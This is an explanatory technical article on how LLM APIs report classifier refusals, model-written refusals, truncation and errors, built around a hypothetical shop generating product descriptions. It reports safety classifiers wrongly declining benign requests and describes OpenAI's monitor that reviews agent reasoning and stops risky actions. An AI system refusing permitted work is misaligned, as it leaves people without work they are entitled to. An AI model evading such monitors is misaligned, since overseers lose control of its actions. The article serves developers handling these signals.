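# Refusal and error signals in LLM APIs, and refusals written into the output

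## How a program receives a model's reply

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in reply to the text it receives. Most people use these models in a chat window, but developers can also reach them through an application programming interface (API). The developer's program sends a request over the internet to the company that runs the model and receives a small package of data containing the generated text. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Google all sell API access.

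A model's reply sometimes does not contain the requested work. The request may get a refusal because it involves, or only seems to involve, something the provider prohibits. Generation may also stop partway because the reply has reached the length limit set by the developer. Neither does much harm in a chat window, where a person who reads "I can't help with that" can rephrase the question or give up. But a program that copies the reply's text into a database will store the refusal unless its author wrote code to detect refusals, and whatever reads the database later will treat that text as the requested output.

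A hypothetical online shop has 10,000 products without descriptions. The developer writes a loop that, for each product, puts the name, materials and dimensions into a prompt, requests a description of about 80 words from a model, and copies the text of the reply into the product's row in the database. The website builds its product pages from those rows, and nobody reads the descriptions before customers do. The description is the deliverable, meaning the text or data that the application requests from the model for use or publication. Outside this example, refusals have appeared in real Amazon listings.

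### The parts of a response

Suppose the loop has reached an oak side table and sends its request to a Claude model. A successful response looks roughly like this, in Anthropic's format, with invented values and some fields left out:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK

{
  "type": "message",
  "role": "assistant",
  "model": "claude-haiku-5-5",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "This side table in solid oak stands 45 cm high and ..."
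    }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "usage": {
    "input_tokens": 180,
    "output_tokens": 140
  }
}
```

The first line carries the HTTP status, a three-digit code that begins every response sent over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. Codes in the 200s mean the server handled the request, codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean something went wrong on the server. Everything below the first line is JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and their values.

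The `content` field holds what the model generated. In Anthropic's format it is a list of blocks, because a reply can include more than text, such as a call to a tool (a function that the developer's program runs for the model). The shop's program needs only the `text` inside the text block.

According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, every successful response from its Messages API has a `stop_reason` field, which gives the reason generation ended. The usual value is `end_turn`, which means the reply came to its natural end. OpenAI calls the equivalent field `finish_reason`, and Google calls it `finishReason`. Here, "stop reason" refers to all three.

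Last comes `usage`, which counts the tokens that went in and came out.

OpenAI arranges the same parts a little differently. The sample response in its *Create chat completion* shows the text in a `message` object inside a list called `choices`, with the stop reason next to that message and the token counts at the end. The message also has a `refusal` field, which is empty in the sample and matters mostly for structured output (output that the API constrains to match a schema the developer supplies).

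### Tokens and the output limit

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude, though this varies by language. An 80-word description is perhaps 480 characters long, or about 140 tokens.

Providers charge by the token, which partly explains why a shop would publish without review. Anthropic's *Models overview*, in a version from late 2026, recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work and lists it from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those lowest prices, with the model's preliminary reasoning switched off, 10,000 requests of the size shown above would cost the shop less than a dollar. A person spending one minute on each description would need about 167 hours to read them all.

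The developer also sets an output limit, which Anthropic calls `max_tokens`. This is the largest number of tokens that the model may generate for one request. Anthropic's *Create a Message* notes that the model may stop before reaching the limit. If a reply does reach it, generation stops there, even in the middle of a sentence or word. Generation that ends before the answer is complete is called truncation. Anthropic illustrates it with sample code that asks for an explanation of quantum physics and allows 10 tokens, or about 35 characters. In the shop, a limit of 100 tokens would cut off a typical 480-character description after about 350 characters.

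The limit is harder to judge with the many current models that reason before the visible answer, because the reasoning tokens count too. Anthropic counts "thinking" tokens toward `max_tokens`, and OpenAI applies its limit to visible and reasoning tokens together. If the shop's developer allows 300 tokens, that looks generous for a 140-token description. But if the model uses 250 of them on reasoning, only 50 remain, and the product page gets about a third of the description.

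The models also have their own limits, but a task like the shop's comes nowhere near them, so for short texts the limit that matters is the one the developer set. Anthropic lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for each of its latest models and a context window (the total text a model can take into account while it generates) of a million tokens.

### The model and the classifiers beside it

A refusal can come from two different pieces of software, and which of them produced it largely decides whether a program can tell.

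One source of refusals is the model itself, which its developers train to decline certain requests civilly. Anthropic writes that a harmless assistant should refuse dangerous requests politely and explain why, which is sensible in a chat with a person. As a result, a model-written refusal is fluent prose that the model generates token by token and that arrives in the `content` field, like any other answer.

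The other is a safety classifier, a separate system that labels the request or the output as permitted or prohibited but does not write the reply. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company makes its classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning Claude models to detect particular kinds of policy violation in real time, and it can run several at once during a conversation, each checking for a different harm. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* likewise describes the filters for the Claude models that Google hosts as a barrier against harmful output that does not directly influence how the model behaves. OpenAI also trains its models to respond safely and adds layers that catch unsafe inputs and outputs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

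When a classifier flags a problem, the provider stops the reply or withholds it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes an additional check that can run before streaming starts (streaming means sending the reply in pieces as the model generates it). If the check fails, the request stops and the user sees no tokens. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that the response may take longer to arrive even when a check passes. Anthropic's API reports this kind of decline with a stop reason reserved for refusals. A classifier refusal is a decline that a classifier triggers and the API reports.

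The classifier's verdict is separate from the reply, so the provider can return it in its own field. Such a field is an out-of-band signal, meaning information about the outcome of a request that is carried separately from the generated content. A program can test it with one line of code, without interpreting any prose. The model's own refusal usually exists only as generated text. When that text appears where the deliverable should be, it is an in-content refusal, and a program has to interpret the text to detect it. OpenAI's `refusal` field is a partial exception, because it holds the model's refusal separately when structured output is used.

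### Four outcomes with the same status code

The shop's loop can therefore receive four kinds of reply, all of them under HTTP status 200.

| Outcome | HTTP status | Content field | Stop reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 200 | The description | Normal finish |
| Classifier refusal | 200 | Nothing, or a fragment | Refusal |
| Model-written refusal | 200 | An apology or explanation | Normal finish |
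| Truncated answer | 200 | The start of a description | Limit reached |

A model-written refusal differs from a complete answer only in what the text means. The API treats the refusal as a normal completion because the model finished writing it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classifies refusals by the form in which they reach the developer, and lists model-generated ones as standard text responses. Token counts don't distinguish refusals from answers either, because a refusal of two or three sentences uses output tokens just as a short description does.

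When a classifier refuses a request, what ends up in the shop's database depends on how the developer happened to write the code that reads the reply. The example in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has status 200, an empty `content` list, 412 input tokens and no output tokens. Python code that takes the first block in the list raises an error, the loop crashes, and the developer finds out. Code that takes the first text block, or an empty string if there is none, doesn't crash, and the product page goes live with a blank space. Anthropic uses this second pattern in several of its own code samples. The sample for general response handling sends refusals to a separate branch first, but others, such as one that asks the model to continue a truncated answer, have no branch for refusals, so a developer who copies one of them unchanged gets the blank space.

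A classifier can also stop a reply after the model has begun to write it. If the reply is streamed, the program may already have received part of it, which Anthropic tells developers to treat as incomplete and discard. This partial text would look just like an answer cut off by the token limit, but raising the limit would not keep the classifier from stopping the reply.

An empty reply is not a reliable sign of a refusal, so a program needs to check the stop reason. The fragment just described is a refusal that contains text, and Anthropic also documents empty replies that are not refusals. The model sometimes ends its turn without writing anything, typically after receiving the results of a tool call, and the stop reason is then an ordinary `end_turn`.

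A missing description is probably the shop's easiest failure to find afterwards, because any database can list the rows without one. Truncated descriptions and refusals are harder to find because they fill the field. A length check might catch some of them, but a polite refusal to describe a hunting knife can easily run to 80 words.

### Failed requests and declined ones

A failed request is a separate case and returns a status code in the 400s or 500s. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists, among others, 401 for a problem with the API key (the secret string that identifies the developer's account), 429 for exceeding a rate limit, 500 for an internal fault and 529 for an overloaded service. The response body contains an `error` object with a type and a message, plus an identifier for support requests. It contains no generated text that a carelessly written program could treat as a description.

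Failures are also hard to miss. Most developers would call the API through the provider's software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the communication. Anthropic's SDK retries transient failures twice by default, waiting longer each time. If the request still fails, the SDK raises an exception, which halts the program unless the developer has written code to handle it. An outage halfway through the shop's 10,000 requests would stop the loop or fill the log with errors, so the developer would know that the remaining products had no descriptions.

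A declined request triggers none of this error handling, because the server processed the request and sent a valid response. The program raises no exception and logs no error. Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss refusals, and advises developers to track them separately. A request that failed because the service was overloaded may succeed unchanged a minute later, but Anthropic says that resending a refused request to the same model usually results in another refusal.

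Some refusals arrive as errors. Anthropic returns codes in the 400s when a request fails its checks on input and copyright. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, and returns an error to an organization that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds. If suspicious cybersecurity activity exceeds set thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access to the models concerned, and requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. Anthropic also notes that a streamed response can fail after starting with status 200, the success code, because the server sends the status code before the model has finished writing.

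So an error status is good evidence that there is nothing to publish, but a 200 is only weak evidence of publishable text. The handler, the application code that turns an API response into a result, a retry or an error, has to distinguish the remaining cases. The shop's loop currently has very little handler code. It stops when the SDK raises an exception and saves everything else under "description".

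## Reading the stop reason when a request is declined

The easiest improvement to the shop's handler is to check the stop reason before saving anything. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report a safety decline in different fields, and some declines arrive as errors with no stop reason.

### Anthropic

Suppose the shop also sells a manual on penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The prompt includes the table of contents, and a classifier flags it. The API returns status 200 and a body with these fields (the explanation is invented):

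```
"content": [],
"stop_reason": "refusal",
"stop_details": {
  "type": "refusal",
  "category": "cyber",
  "explanation": "This request might help someone attack computers."
}
```

The `stop_details` object is null for every other stop reason. Its `category` field gives the policy area that triggered the classifier. Anthropic defines five categories. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

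| Category | What the classifier suspects | Harmless request that might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with malware, exploits or other cyber harm | A description of the penetration-testing manual |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | A description of a school microbiology kit |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | A description of a textbook on training language models |
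| `reasoning_extraction` | An attempt to get the model's internal reasoning into the reply | Any product, if the prompt asks for a "reasoning" field |
| `general_harms` | A breach of some other part of the usage policy | A description of a hunting knife |

For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger a refusal. It gives no error rates, but as of September 2026 it reports low volumes of false positives for `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`, and it charges for refusals in those three categories even when there is no output. False positives are therefore probably more common under `cyber` and `general_harms`, so the shop's requests about the manual and the knife are more likely to be wrongly declined than those about the microbiology kit.

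The `reasoning_extraction` category could still cause the shop the most trouble, because the cause usually lies in the prompt and the shop uses one prompt for all 10,000 products. A developer who wonders why the model chose certain phrases might ask for JSON with a `reasoning` field beside the product description. Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes, along with scratchpad sections that the model fills in before it answers. The wording that triggers the refusal can also be in a tool description or in the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application sends with each request). The developer can fix the problem by changing the prompt, for instance to ask for a short explanation of the answer, which Anthropic allows.

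Some refusals fit none of the five categories, and then both `category` and `explanation` are null. Anthropic describes this null as a normal, permanent value. A handler should therefore detect refusals by checking `stop_reason`, because checking for a category will miss some of them. The explanation is meant for people to read, and Anthropic may reword it at any time, so a program can display or log the text but shouldn't search it for particular phrases.

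Anthropic's safety classifiers set the `refusal` stop reason, so a dashboard that counts `refusal` responses leaves out the refusals that the model writes itself. Anthropic's quick reference to the stop reasons is easy to misread on this point because it describes `refusal` as Claude declining to respond.

Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a refusal, or to clear the conversation history, because otherwise the refusals continue. The shop's loop sends each product in a fresh request, so one flagged product doesn't affect the next.

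A request that fails the input or copyright check gets a status in the 400s and no stop reason. Anthropic also returns a 400 for mistakes in the request, such as a missing tool result, so a developer needs the error message to tell a policy decision from a mistake.

In one Anthropic product, Managed Agents, the stop reason may not show a refusal. Managed Agents is a hosted service for agents, which are systems that let a model use tools to carry out a task over many steps. When a classifier refuses a turn, the session goes idle, and the stop reason can be an ordinary `end_turn`. The `stop_details` object can also be null on a refused turn, so Anthropic tells developers to check both fields and treat the turn as refused if either has the type `refusal`.

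### Google

Google's filters for its Gemini models can block a prompt before the model receives it, or block an answer that the model has generated. The signal is in a different place each time. According to Google's *Process blocked responses*, the response to a blocked prompt has a `promptFeedback` field and no `candidates`, the list that normally holds the answer. When the filter blocks the answer instead, `candidates` is there, with a `finishReason` and no content. Cut down to the essential fields, the two responses look like this:

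```
Blocked prompt:
{ "promptFeedback": { "blockReason": "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" } }

Blocked answer:
{ "candidates": [ { "finishReason": "SAFETY" } ] }
```

When Google blocks the prompt, the response contains no candidates, so a handler that checks only `finishReason` has nothing to check. The Python sample in Google's *Safety and content filters* reads the first candidate's finish reason directly, which would raise an exception in that case. The Go sample on the same page first checks that the candidate list isn't empty.

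A blocked answer can be easier to miss than an exception. In Google's Python SDK, its text is `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. If the shop's program inserts that value into a page template, the oak side table may go on sale with the description "None".

For a blocked prompt, Google lists three values of `blockReason`. `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` usually refers to child sexual abuse material, `BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED` gives no reason, and `OTHER` covers everything else. For a blocked answer, the `finishReason` also identifies the filter:

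- `SAFETY` comes from the content filters that developers can adjust, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content.
- `RECITATION` comes from the citation filter, which stops text that may repeat an existing source. A description that reproduced a manufacturer's well-known advertising copy might set it off.
- `SPII` comes from a fixed filter for sensitive personal information.
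- `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` comes from a fixed filter too, and again usually refers to child sexual abuse material.

A normal answer ends with `STOP`. An answer can also end with `OTHER`, which isn't necessarily a safety decision. When explaining `OTHER`, Google mentions that the service doesn't support every language.

The filter settings determine whether a developer sees `SAFETY`. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, Google's documentation gives `OFF` as the default for the adjustable filters, so they block nothing and return no scores. But the instructions for raw HTTP requests on the same page give `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default. It is therefore safer to set the threshold explicitly.

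A strict threshold can block fairly innocent text. In one demonstration, Google tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks it for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With all four filters at their strictest setting, the harassment filter blocks the answer. It rates the probability of harm at 0.72 and the severity at 0.31, both on scales from 0 to 1. The API returns these scores in a `safetyRatings` list, where the entry for the filter that blocked the answer has `blocked` set to true. If the program logs this list, a Google refusal is easier to diagnose than most.

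### OpenAI

OpenAI's older text interface, Chat Completions, uses a finish reason much as Anthropic does. When a filter intervenes, the response can have status 200 and a `finish_reason` of `content_filter` instead of `stop`. *How to Fix "Request blocked by safety system" in the OpenAI API*, a third-party troubleshooting guide, describes the text in such a response as truncated. It also says that OpenAI may instead return an `invalid_request_error` with a message about content policy, so a handler needs to cover both cases.

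The newer Responses API has no `finish_reason`. A developer who moves the shop's loop to it and keeps the old check is testing a field that no longer exists. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* describes a `status` field in its place, with the values `completed`, `failed`, `in_progress`, `cancelled`, `queued` and `incomplete`. If a content filter stops the answer, the relevant fields are:

```
"status": "incomplete",
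"incomplete_details": { "reason": "content_filter" }
```

A response can have the status `incomplete` for reasons other than a filter. OpenAI lists three: `max_output_tokens` (the token limit), `max_messages`, and `steered` (the application sent new instructions while the model was still working). A program should therefore check the reason before raising the token limit and retrying.

The Responses API can also return moderation scores, a feature that OpenAI's *Changelog* dates to June 4, 2026. If the developer asks for them in the request, scores for both the input and the generated output arrive in the same response as the answer. A high score doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has withheld anything.

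When the model fails to generate a response, the `error` object holds a code and a message. One code is `invalid_prompt`, whose name could mean that the prompt was either malformed or prohibited.

OpenAI has other safety errors that concern the customer more than the particular request. One is the `cyber_policy` error, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that legitimate security research may trigger it. With each request, customers can send a `safety_identifier`, a stable code for the person using their application. OpenAI may then suspend only the user who caused the problem, rather than the whole organization's access to the models concerned. OpenAI can also block an individual user over biological or chemical activity. Every later GPT-5 request with that user's identifier returns an `identifier blocked` error, and OpenAI says it currently can't undo the block.

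As of August 2026, the general list in OpenAI's *Error codes* includes none of these. It covers authentication, quotas, overload and server faults, and its only entry under status 403 concerns unsupported countries.

### The misalignment error

By late 2026, OpenAI's reference listed five members in the `error` object, including `misalignment`. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Cancel a response* listed only a code and a message. The `misalignment` member appears to be part of a monitoring system that OpenAI released with its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026.

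OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent has understood its instructions, rather than one that filters prohibited content. The system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions when a mistake would matter, as in moving or opening sensitive data or making destructive changes. If it blocks a request before streaming begins, the API returns status 403 with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI tells developers to match that code rather than the message.

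The `misalignment` member probably holds the monitor's findings, because OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* directs API users to the returned error for the full explanation, and the object would need somewhere to put that explanation. The same article says no detailed explanation is available for requests with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store the customer's data. A handler therefore shouldn't depend on the member being filled, and it can recognise the stop without it.

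OpenAI says that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's work, and isn't proof that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. Since the monitor runs alongside the agent, an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the request doesn't reverse the action. OpenAI therefore advises against retrying automatically, and the API offers no general way to resume the conversation.

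The shop's loop is unlikely to get this error, because it only requests text and doesn't let the model take actions. In the Responses API, OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the request uses one of three ways of preserving context between calls: persisted reasoning, a WebSocket connection, or OpenAI's compaction of long conversations. Other Responses API requests can produce an alert but not a stop, and the system doesn't cover Chat Completions. If the shop replaced its loop with an agent that edited the product database directly, the developer would need to handle the error and check which rows the agent had already changed.

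### Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock

Many companies reach these models through a cloud provider, which may add its own filters. Microsoft documents a chat completion on Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, as returning either status 200 with the usual response or a separate Azure error object. In 2025, a prompt flagged by the content filter produced a 400 error with the code `content_filter`, and a flagged answer produced a 200 with `content_filter` as its `finish_reason`. The shop's loop would stop at a flagged prompt and save whatever was left of a flagged answer.

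Azure can also block a customer's whole resource, the unit through which an account reaches the models. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, Alvarez (2025) posted a 403 error to a Microsoft forum, in which Microsoft said it had temporarily blocked the resource over behaviour that might violate its content policy. Alvarez suspected that the cause was study material with explicit medical terms, uploaded by medical students, and had expected the API to deny only the offending request. This is one customer's account and the cause is a guess, but the error shows that a safety decision on Azure can also stop acceptable requests.

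Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon Web Services, offers models from several companies. In 2025, its own Converse API had two stop reasons for declined requests, `content_filtered` and, for filters that the customer configures, `guardrail_intervened`. With `guardrail_intervened`, the content could include a message the customer had written in advance, such as an apology, and a program that ignored the stop reason would publish it as the deliverable. Since June 1, 2026, Bedrock has also offered OpenAI models through an endpoint compatible with the Responses API. OpenAI notes that supported features vary by region, and a developer who switches to that endpoint should test that the safety fields still arrive.

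### Refusals in the middle of a stream

With streaming, a program receives the text of a response before the stop reason. An Anthropic stream opens with a `message_start` event, in which the stop reason is null. The text follows in pieces. The stop reason comes near the end, in a `message_delta` event, and Anthropic notes that no other event provides it. If a classifier stops the response, that event also contains `stop_details`.

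Suppose the shop adds a chat assistant for customers and displays text as it streams in. A customer may have read two sentences about a pesticide before the refusal arrives. The program can then replace the text on the screen with a notice and keep the fragment out of the conversation history. It could instead hold the whole answer until the stop reason arrives, but then streaming wouldn't make the assistant feel faster.

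If no reader is waiting for the output, a program can collect the pieces in memory and write them to the database only after a normal finish. It may still have to stream, because Anthropic's Python SDK requires streaming once `max_tokens` exceeds roughly 21,000. This would affect a shop that generated whole catalogues in one request, but not one that generated 80-word descriptions.

OpenAI's Responses API marks the end of an unsuccessful stream with different events. *Responses API streaming*, a guide in OpenAI's developer forum, describes three:

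- `response.incomplete` means that generation stopped early, and its details separate a content filter from the token limit.
- `response.failed` means that generation failed, and it carries the error code and message.
- `error` reports a fault in the stream itself.

The safety errors described above can also occur during streaming. For organizations with zero data retention, OpenAI may return `cyber_policy` among other streaming events after a single suspicious request. The misalignment error can also arrive after output has begun. As with Anthropic's streams, the HTTP status doesn't indicate errors that occur at that point.

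OpenAI sometimes avoids the problem by running an additional check before streaming starts, as a first, mild measure against a user who may be violating its policies. OpenAI's guide gives no code for a failed check, so it is safest to treat an empty stream as a sign that the request produced nothing usable.

A network fault can also end a stream without a final event. Microsoft warns that an interrupted stream may never deliver its last chunk, which holds the token counts, and a stop reason can be lost in the same way. A handler should therefore treat a response as complete only after receiving an explicit signal that it finished normally. If it only checks that `refusal` and `content_filter` are absent, it will accept a partial answer from a broken connection.

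### The signals compared

The table leaves out rate limits, server faults and refusals that the model writes itself.

| Provider and event | Where the signal sits | HTTP status | What the content holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: classifier refusal | `stop_reason` is `refusal`; details in `stop_details` | 200 | Nothing, or a fragment to discard |
| Anthropic: input or copyright check | Error object | 400s | Nothing |
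| Google: blocked prompt | `promptFeedback.blockReason` | 200 | No candidates |
| Google: blocked answer | `finishReason`, for example `SAFETY` | 200 | A candidate without content |
| OpenAI Chat Completions: content filter | `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | 200 | Truncated text |
| OpenAI Responses: content filter | `incomplete_details.reason` is `content_filter` | 200 | Any output produced before the stop |
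| OpenAI: suspicious cyber activity | Error code `cyber_policy` | Error status, or 200 if the stream has begun | Nothing, or a fragment |
| OpenAI: misalignment stop | Error code `misalignment_policy_violation` | 403, or 200 if the stream has begun | Nothing, or a fragment |
| Azure OpenAI: flagged prompt (2025) | Error code `content_filter` | 400 | Nothing |
| Azure OpenAI: flagged answer (2025) | `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | 200 | Truncated text, or nothing |
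| Azure OpenAI: blocked resource (2025) | Error code `Forbidden` | 403 | Nothing |
| Amazon Bedrock Converse: filter (2025) | `stopReason` is `content_filtered` or `guardrail_intervened` | 200 | Varies; may be the customer's preset message |

Most of these signals are recent. Anthropic introduced the `refusal` stop reason for streamed responses with its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. OpenAI began sorting requests by risk with GPT-5 in August 2025. Google had documented its two-part scheme by September 10, 2025. The misalignment error dates from September 2026, so any handler last revised before then has no branch for it.

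## Recognising a reply that was cut short

A reply can also stop early simply because it ran out of room. Providers report truncation in the same fields as safety declines, but with different values:

| Provider | Signal | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` | The developer's output limit |
| Anthropic | `stop_reason` is `model_context_window_exceeded` | The model's context window |
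| OpenAI Chat Completions | `finish_reason` is `length` | Either |
| OpenAI Responses | `status` is `incomplete`, with the reason `max_output_tokens` | Either |
| Google | `finishReason` is `MAX_TOKENS` | The developer's output limit |

Anthropic can return the context-window value on Claude 4.5 and later models, while earlier models need a beta setting. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives `max_output_tokens` as the reason both when a reply reaches the output limit and when it fills the context window, although raising the output limit doesn't help in the second case. The shop's short requests never fill the window, but summarising a supplier's entire archive might.

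### When "stop" doesn't mean finished

According to OpenAI's *Chat*, the finish reason `stop` means that the model reached either a natural stopping point or a stop sequence. A stop sequence is a string that the developer chooses in advance, and generation ends as soon as the model produces it.

Suppose the shop wants one-paragraph descriptions and sets a blank line as the stop sequence. This works for most products. But if the model begins a reply with "Here is the description:" and a blank line, generation ends there with the finish reason `stop`, and the shop receives only those four words.

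According to comments in OpenAI's sample code, the status `completed` in the Responses API can mean either that the model finished its reply or that it reached a stop sequence. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* defines `STOP` in nearly the same words. Anthropic has a separate stop reason for the second case, `stop_sequence`, and a field that contains the sequence that ended the reply.

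OpenAI's sample suggests checking whether the text ends with one of the stop sequences, which works only if the API leaves the sequence in the text. Setting no stop sequences and asking for a single paragraph in the prompt is simpler. `stop` then means only that the model ended the reply on its own, which includes replies where it wrote a refusal.

### Paused turns

Anthropic's `pause_turn` marks a reply that is unfinished but hasn't reached a token limit. Suppose the shop lets Claude look up missing dimensions with web search, a tool that runs on Anthropic's servers. Claude can search several times within one request, but after 10 iterations (the default limit) the API returns the unfinished reply. Any text in it may be a remark such as "I'll check the manufacturer's site", which the shop's loop would save as the description.

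To let Claude finish, the program adds the response's content to the conversation unchanged and sends the request again with the same tools. It shouldn't add a "please continue" message. If the response includes a `container` (the workspace that holds files from code execution), the program also has to send back the container's ID, or it loses the files.

The next response contains only the remaining part of the turn, so the program needs to keep the earlier parts to assemble the whole text. Anthropic's sample loop makes at most five requests and then returns the last response even if the turn is still paused, so the calling code has to check the stop reason again.

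When Claude calls a tool that the developer's program runs, the stop reason is `tool_use` instead. That turn is also unfinished, and the program continues it by returning the tool's result.

### Effects on prose, JSON and tool calls

How much harm truncation does depends largely on what the program does with the text next. Prose is the worst case for the shop, because nothing in its loop needs the text to be complete. This description of a candle is truncated:

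```
This scented candle burns for about 40 hours and comes in a
reusable glass jar. It makes a thoughtful gift.
```

The full version would have ended with "Never leave a burning candle unattended." Most cuts fall mid-sentence, where a check for final punctuation would catch them. This one fell between two sentences, so only the stop reason shows that anything is missing.

Truncated JSON usually causes an error:

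```
{"title": "Oak side table", "description": "This side table in solid oak
```

The description has no closing quotation mark, so Python's JSON parser raises an exception, which alerts the developer. Structured output doesn't prevent truncation. OpenAI lists the token limit as one reason a reply may not match the developer's schema. Structured output also generates fields in the schema's order, so truncation removes the last fields first. If a shop puts safety warnings at the end of its schema, a truncated reply will lose them before it loses the title.

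The parser doesn't catch every case. Some programs pass broken JSON through a repair tool that adds missing quotation marks and brackets, which would turn the example above into a valid record with half a description. Formats without a closing mark are even riskier. If the shop asks for 50 products as comma-separated values and the reply reaches the limit at the end of row 38, the program receives 38 valid rows.

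A truncated tool call can do more damage than a bad description, because the program acts on it. Suppose an agent is setting the price of a sofa to 1299, and the arguments stop here:

```
update_price: {"sku": "SOFA-12", "price": 129
```

When a reply reaches the token limit partway through a tool call, the stop reason is `max_tokens`. A program that runs tools only when it sees `tool_use` will ignore the unfinished call, but one that looks for tool calls in the content may try to run it. With Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*, the API sends the arguments in pieces without checking that they are valid JSON, and the limit can cut a value in two.

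Anthropic tells developers to handle parsing errors, check the stop reason, and then either retry with a higher limit or repair the partial input. Repair would be a mistake here, because adding the missing bracket produces a valid call that sells the sofa for 129. OpenAI advises developers to validate a tool's arguments before running it, but an ordinary validation check would also accept 129. A retry costs a little more but avoids guessing the missing input.

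### When reasoning uses up the limit

Since reasoning counts toward the output limit, it can use up the whole limit and leave no description at all.

OpenAI says its reasoning models may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one request, and it charges for them even if no answer appears. It recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try these models. That is a lot for an 80-word description, but developers can lower it after seeing real token counts. OpenAI's sample code sets a limit of 300 tokens and prints one message if there is partial text and another if the reasoning used the whole limit.

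Google's models can behave the same way. *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 100 tokens that returned an empty text field and the finish reason `MAX_TOKENS`. The reported total was 109 tokens, 10 of them from the prompt. Google reports reasoning tokens in `thoughtsTokenCount`. Developers can't switch reasoning off for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

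With Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. An output token limit that is enough for the oak table may therefore be too low for a telescope with a long specification. Anthropic warns that a limit chosen for replies without thinking is often too small once thinking starts. The response shows how many output tokens went to thinking, which is 312 of 348 in Anthropic's example.

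Changing models can introduce the problem without any other change to the code. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Sonnet 5 uses adaptive thinking when a request leaves out the thinking setting. AWS tells customers to reconsider their limits for any work that previously ran without it.

An empty reply doesn't always come with a truncation code. In *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, a user describes a response that contained reasoning but no answer, with the finish reason `STOP`. The response was far below the limit of 65,536 tokens, so raising the limit wouldn't have helped. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, from September 2025, another user reports that a truncated reply was marked complete. These are individual reports about older models, and the providers may since have fixed the faults. Still, the shop can easily guard against the first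 fault by rejecting any empty description, whatever the stop reason.

### Raising the limit, continuing or discarding

For short texts, the best remedy is to raise the limit and send the request again. A higher limit costs nothing by itself, because the provider charges only for tokens that the model generates. Even if the shop raised its limit from 100 tokens to 1,000 and all 10,000 replies used the full amount, the output would cost $5 at the lowest Haiku 5.5 price. It is better to control the length of a description through the prompt than through the token limit.

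If reasoning caused the truncation, the developer can also lower the effort setting, which guides how much the model reasons. Anthropic suggests raising the output limit when the reasoning improves the answer and lowering the effort when the model overthinks. The side table probably needs very little reasoning. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* describes a related precaution in Docker Agent, a tool for running AI agents. Docker Agent automatically raises the minimum output limit for small internal jobs, such as generating titles, so that hidden reasoning can't use up all the space.

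Raising the token limit sometimes only makes the failure more expensive. OpenAI's JSON mode, an older feature that produces valid JSON but doesn't enforce a schema, can generate whitespace until it reaches the limit if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. The API catches the simplest form of this mistake by returning an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation.

Continuing from the partial text makes more sense for long prose, such as a 5,000-word buying guide, where starting again would waste most of the work. Anthropic's sample code sends the original prompt, the text so far and the message "Please continue from where you left off." It makes up to three requests and joins the results.

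The sample has two weaknesses for unattended use. If the third piece also reaches the limit, the function returns the joined text with no sign that it is incomplete. The loop ends on any stop reason other than `max_tokens`, so a classifier refusal during the second request makes the function return the first piece as if it were the whole guide. The join may also need checking, since the model might repeat a few words or begin the next piece with a remark about continuing.

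Continuing a cut-off reply works poorly for structured data, because one repeated character can break the JSON. Anthropic tells developers to retry an incomplete tool call with a higher token limit. A program also can't continue a reply if reasoning used every token, because there is no visible text to continue from.

If a retry also fails, the shop should discard the fragment and leave the row empty. Most customers would rather see no description than one that stops before the safety warning.

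### A truncation notice inside the text

Anthropic's documentation offers another way to handle truncation, which is to tell the reader. Its sample function checks for both truncation codes and adds a notice to the end of the text. With the side table, the result would look like this:

```
This side table in solid oak stands 45 cm high and has a

[Response truncated due to max_tokens limit]
```

In a chat window this is helpful. The reader learns that the answer is incomplete and can ask for the rest.

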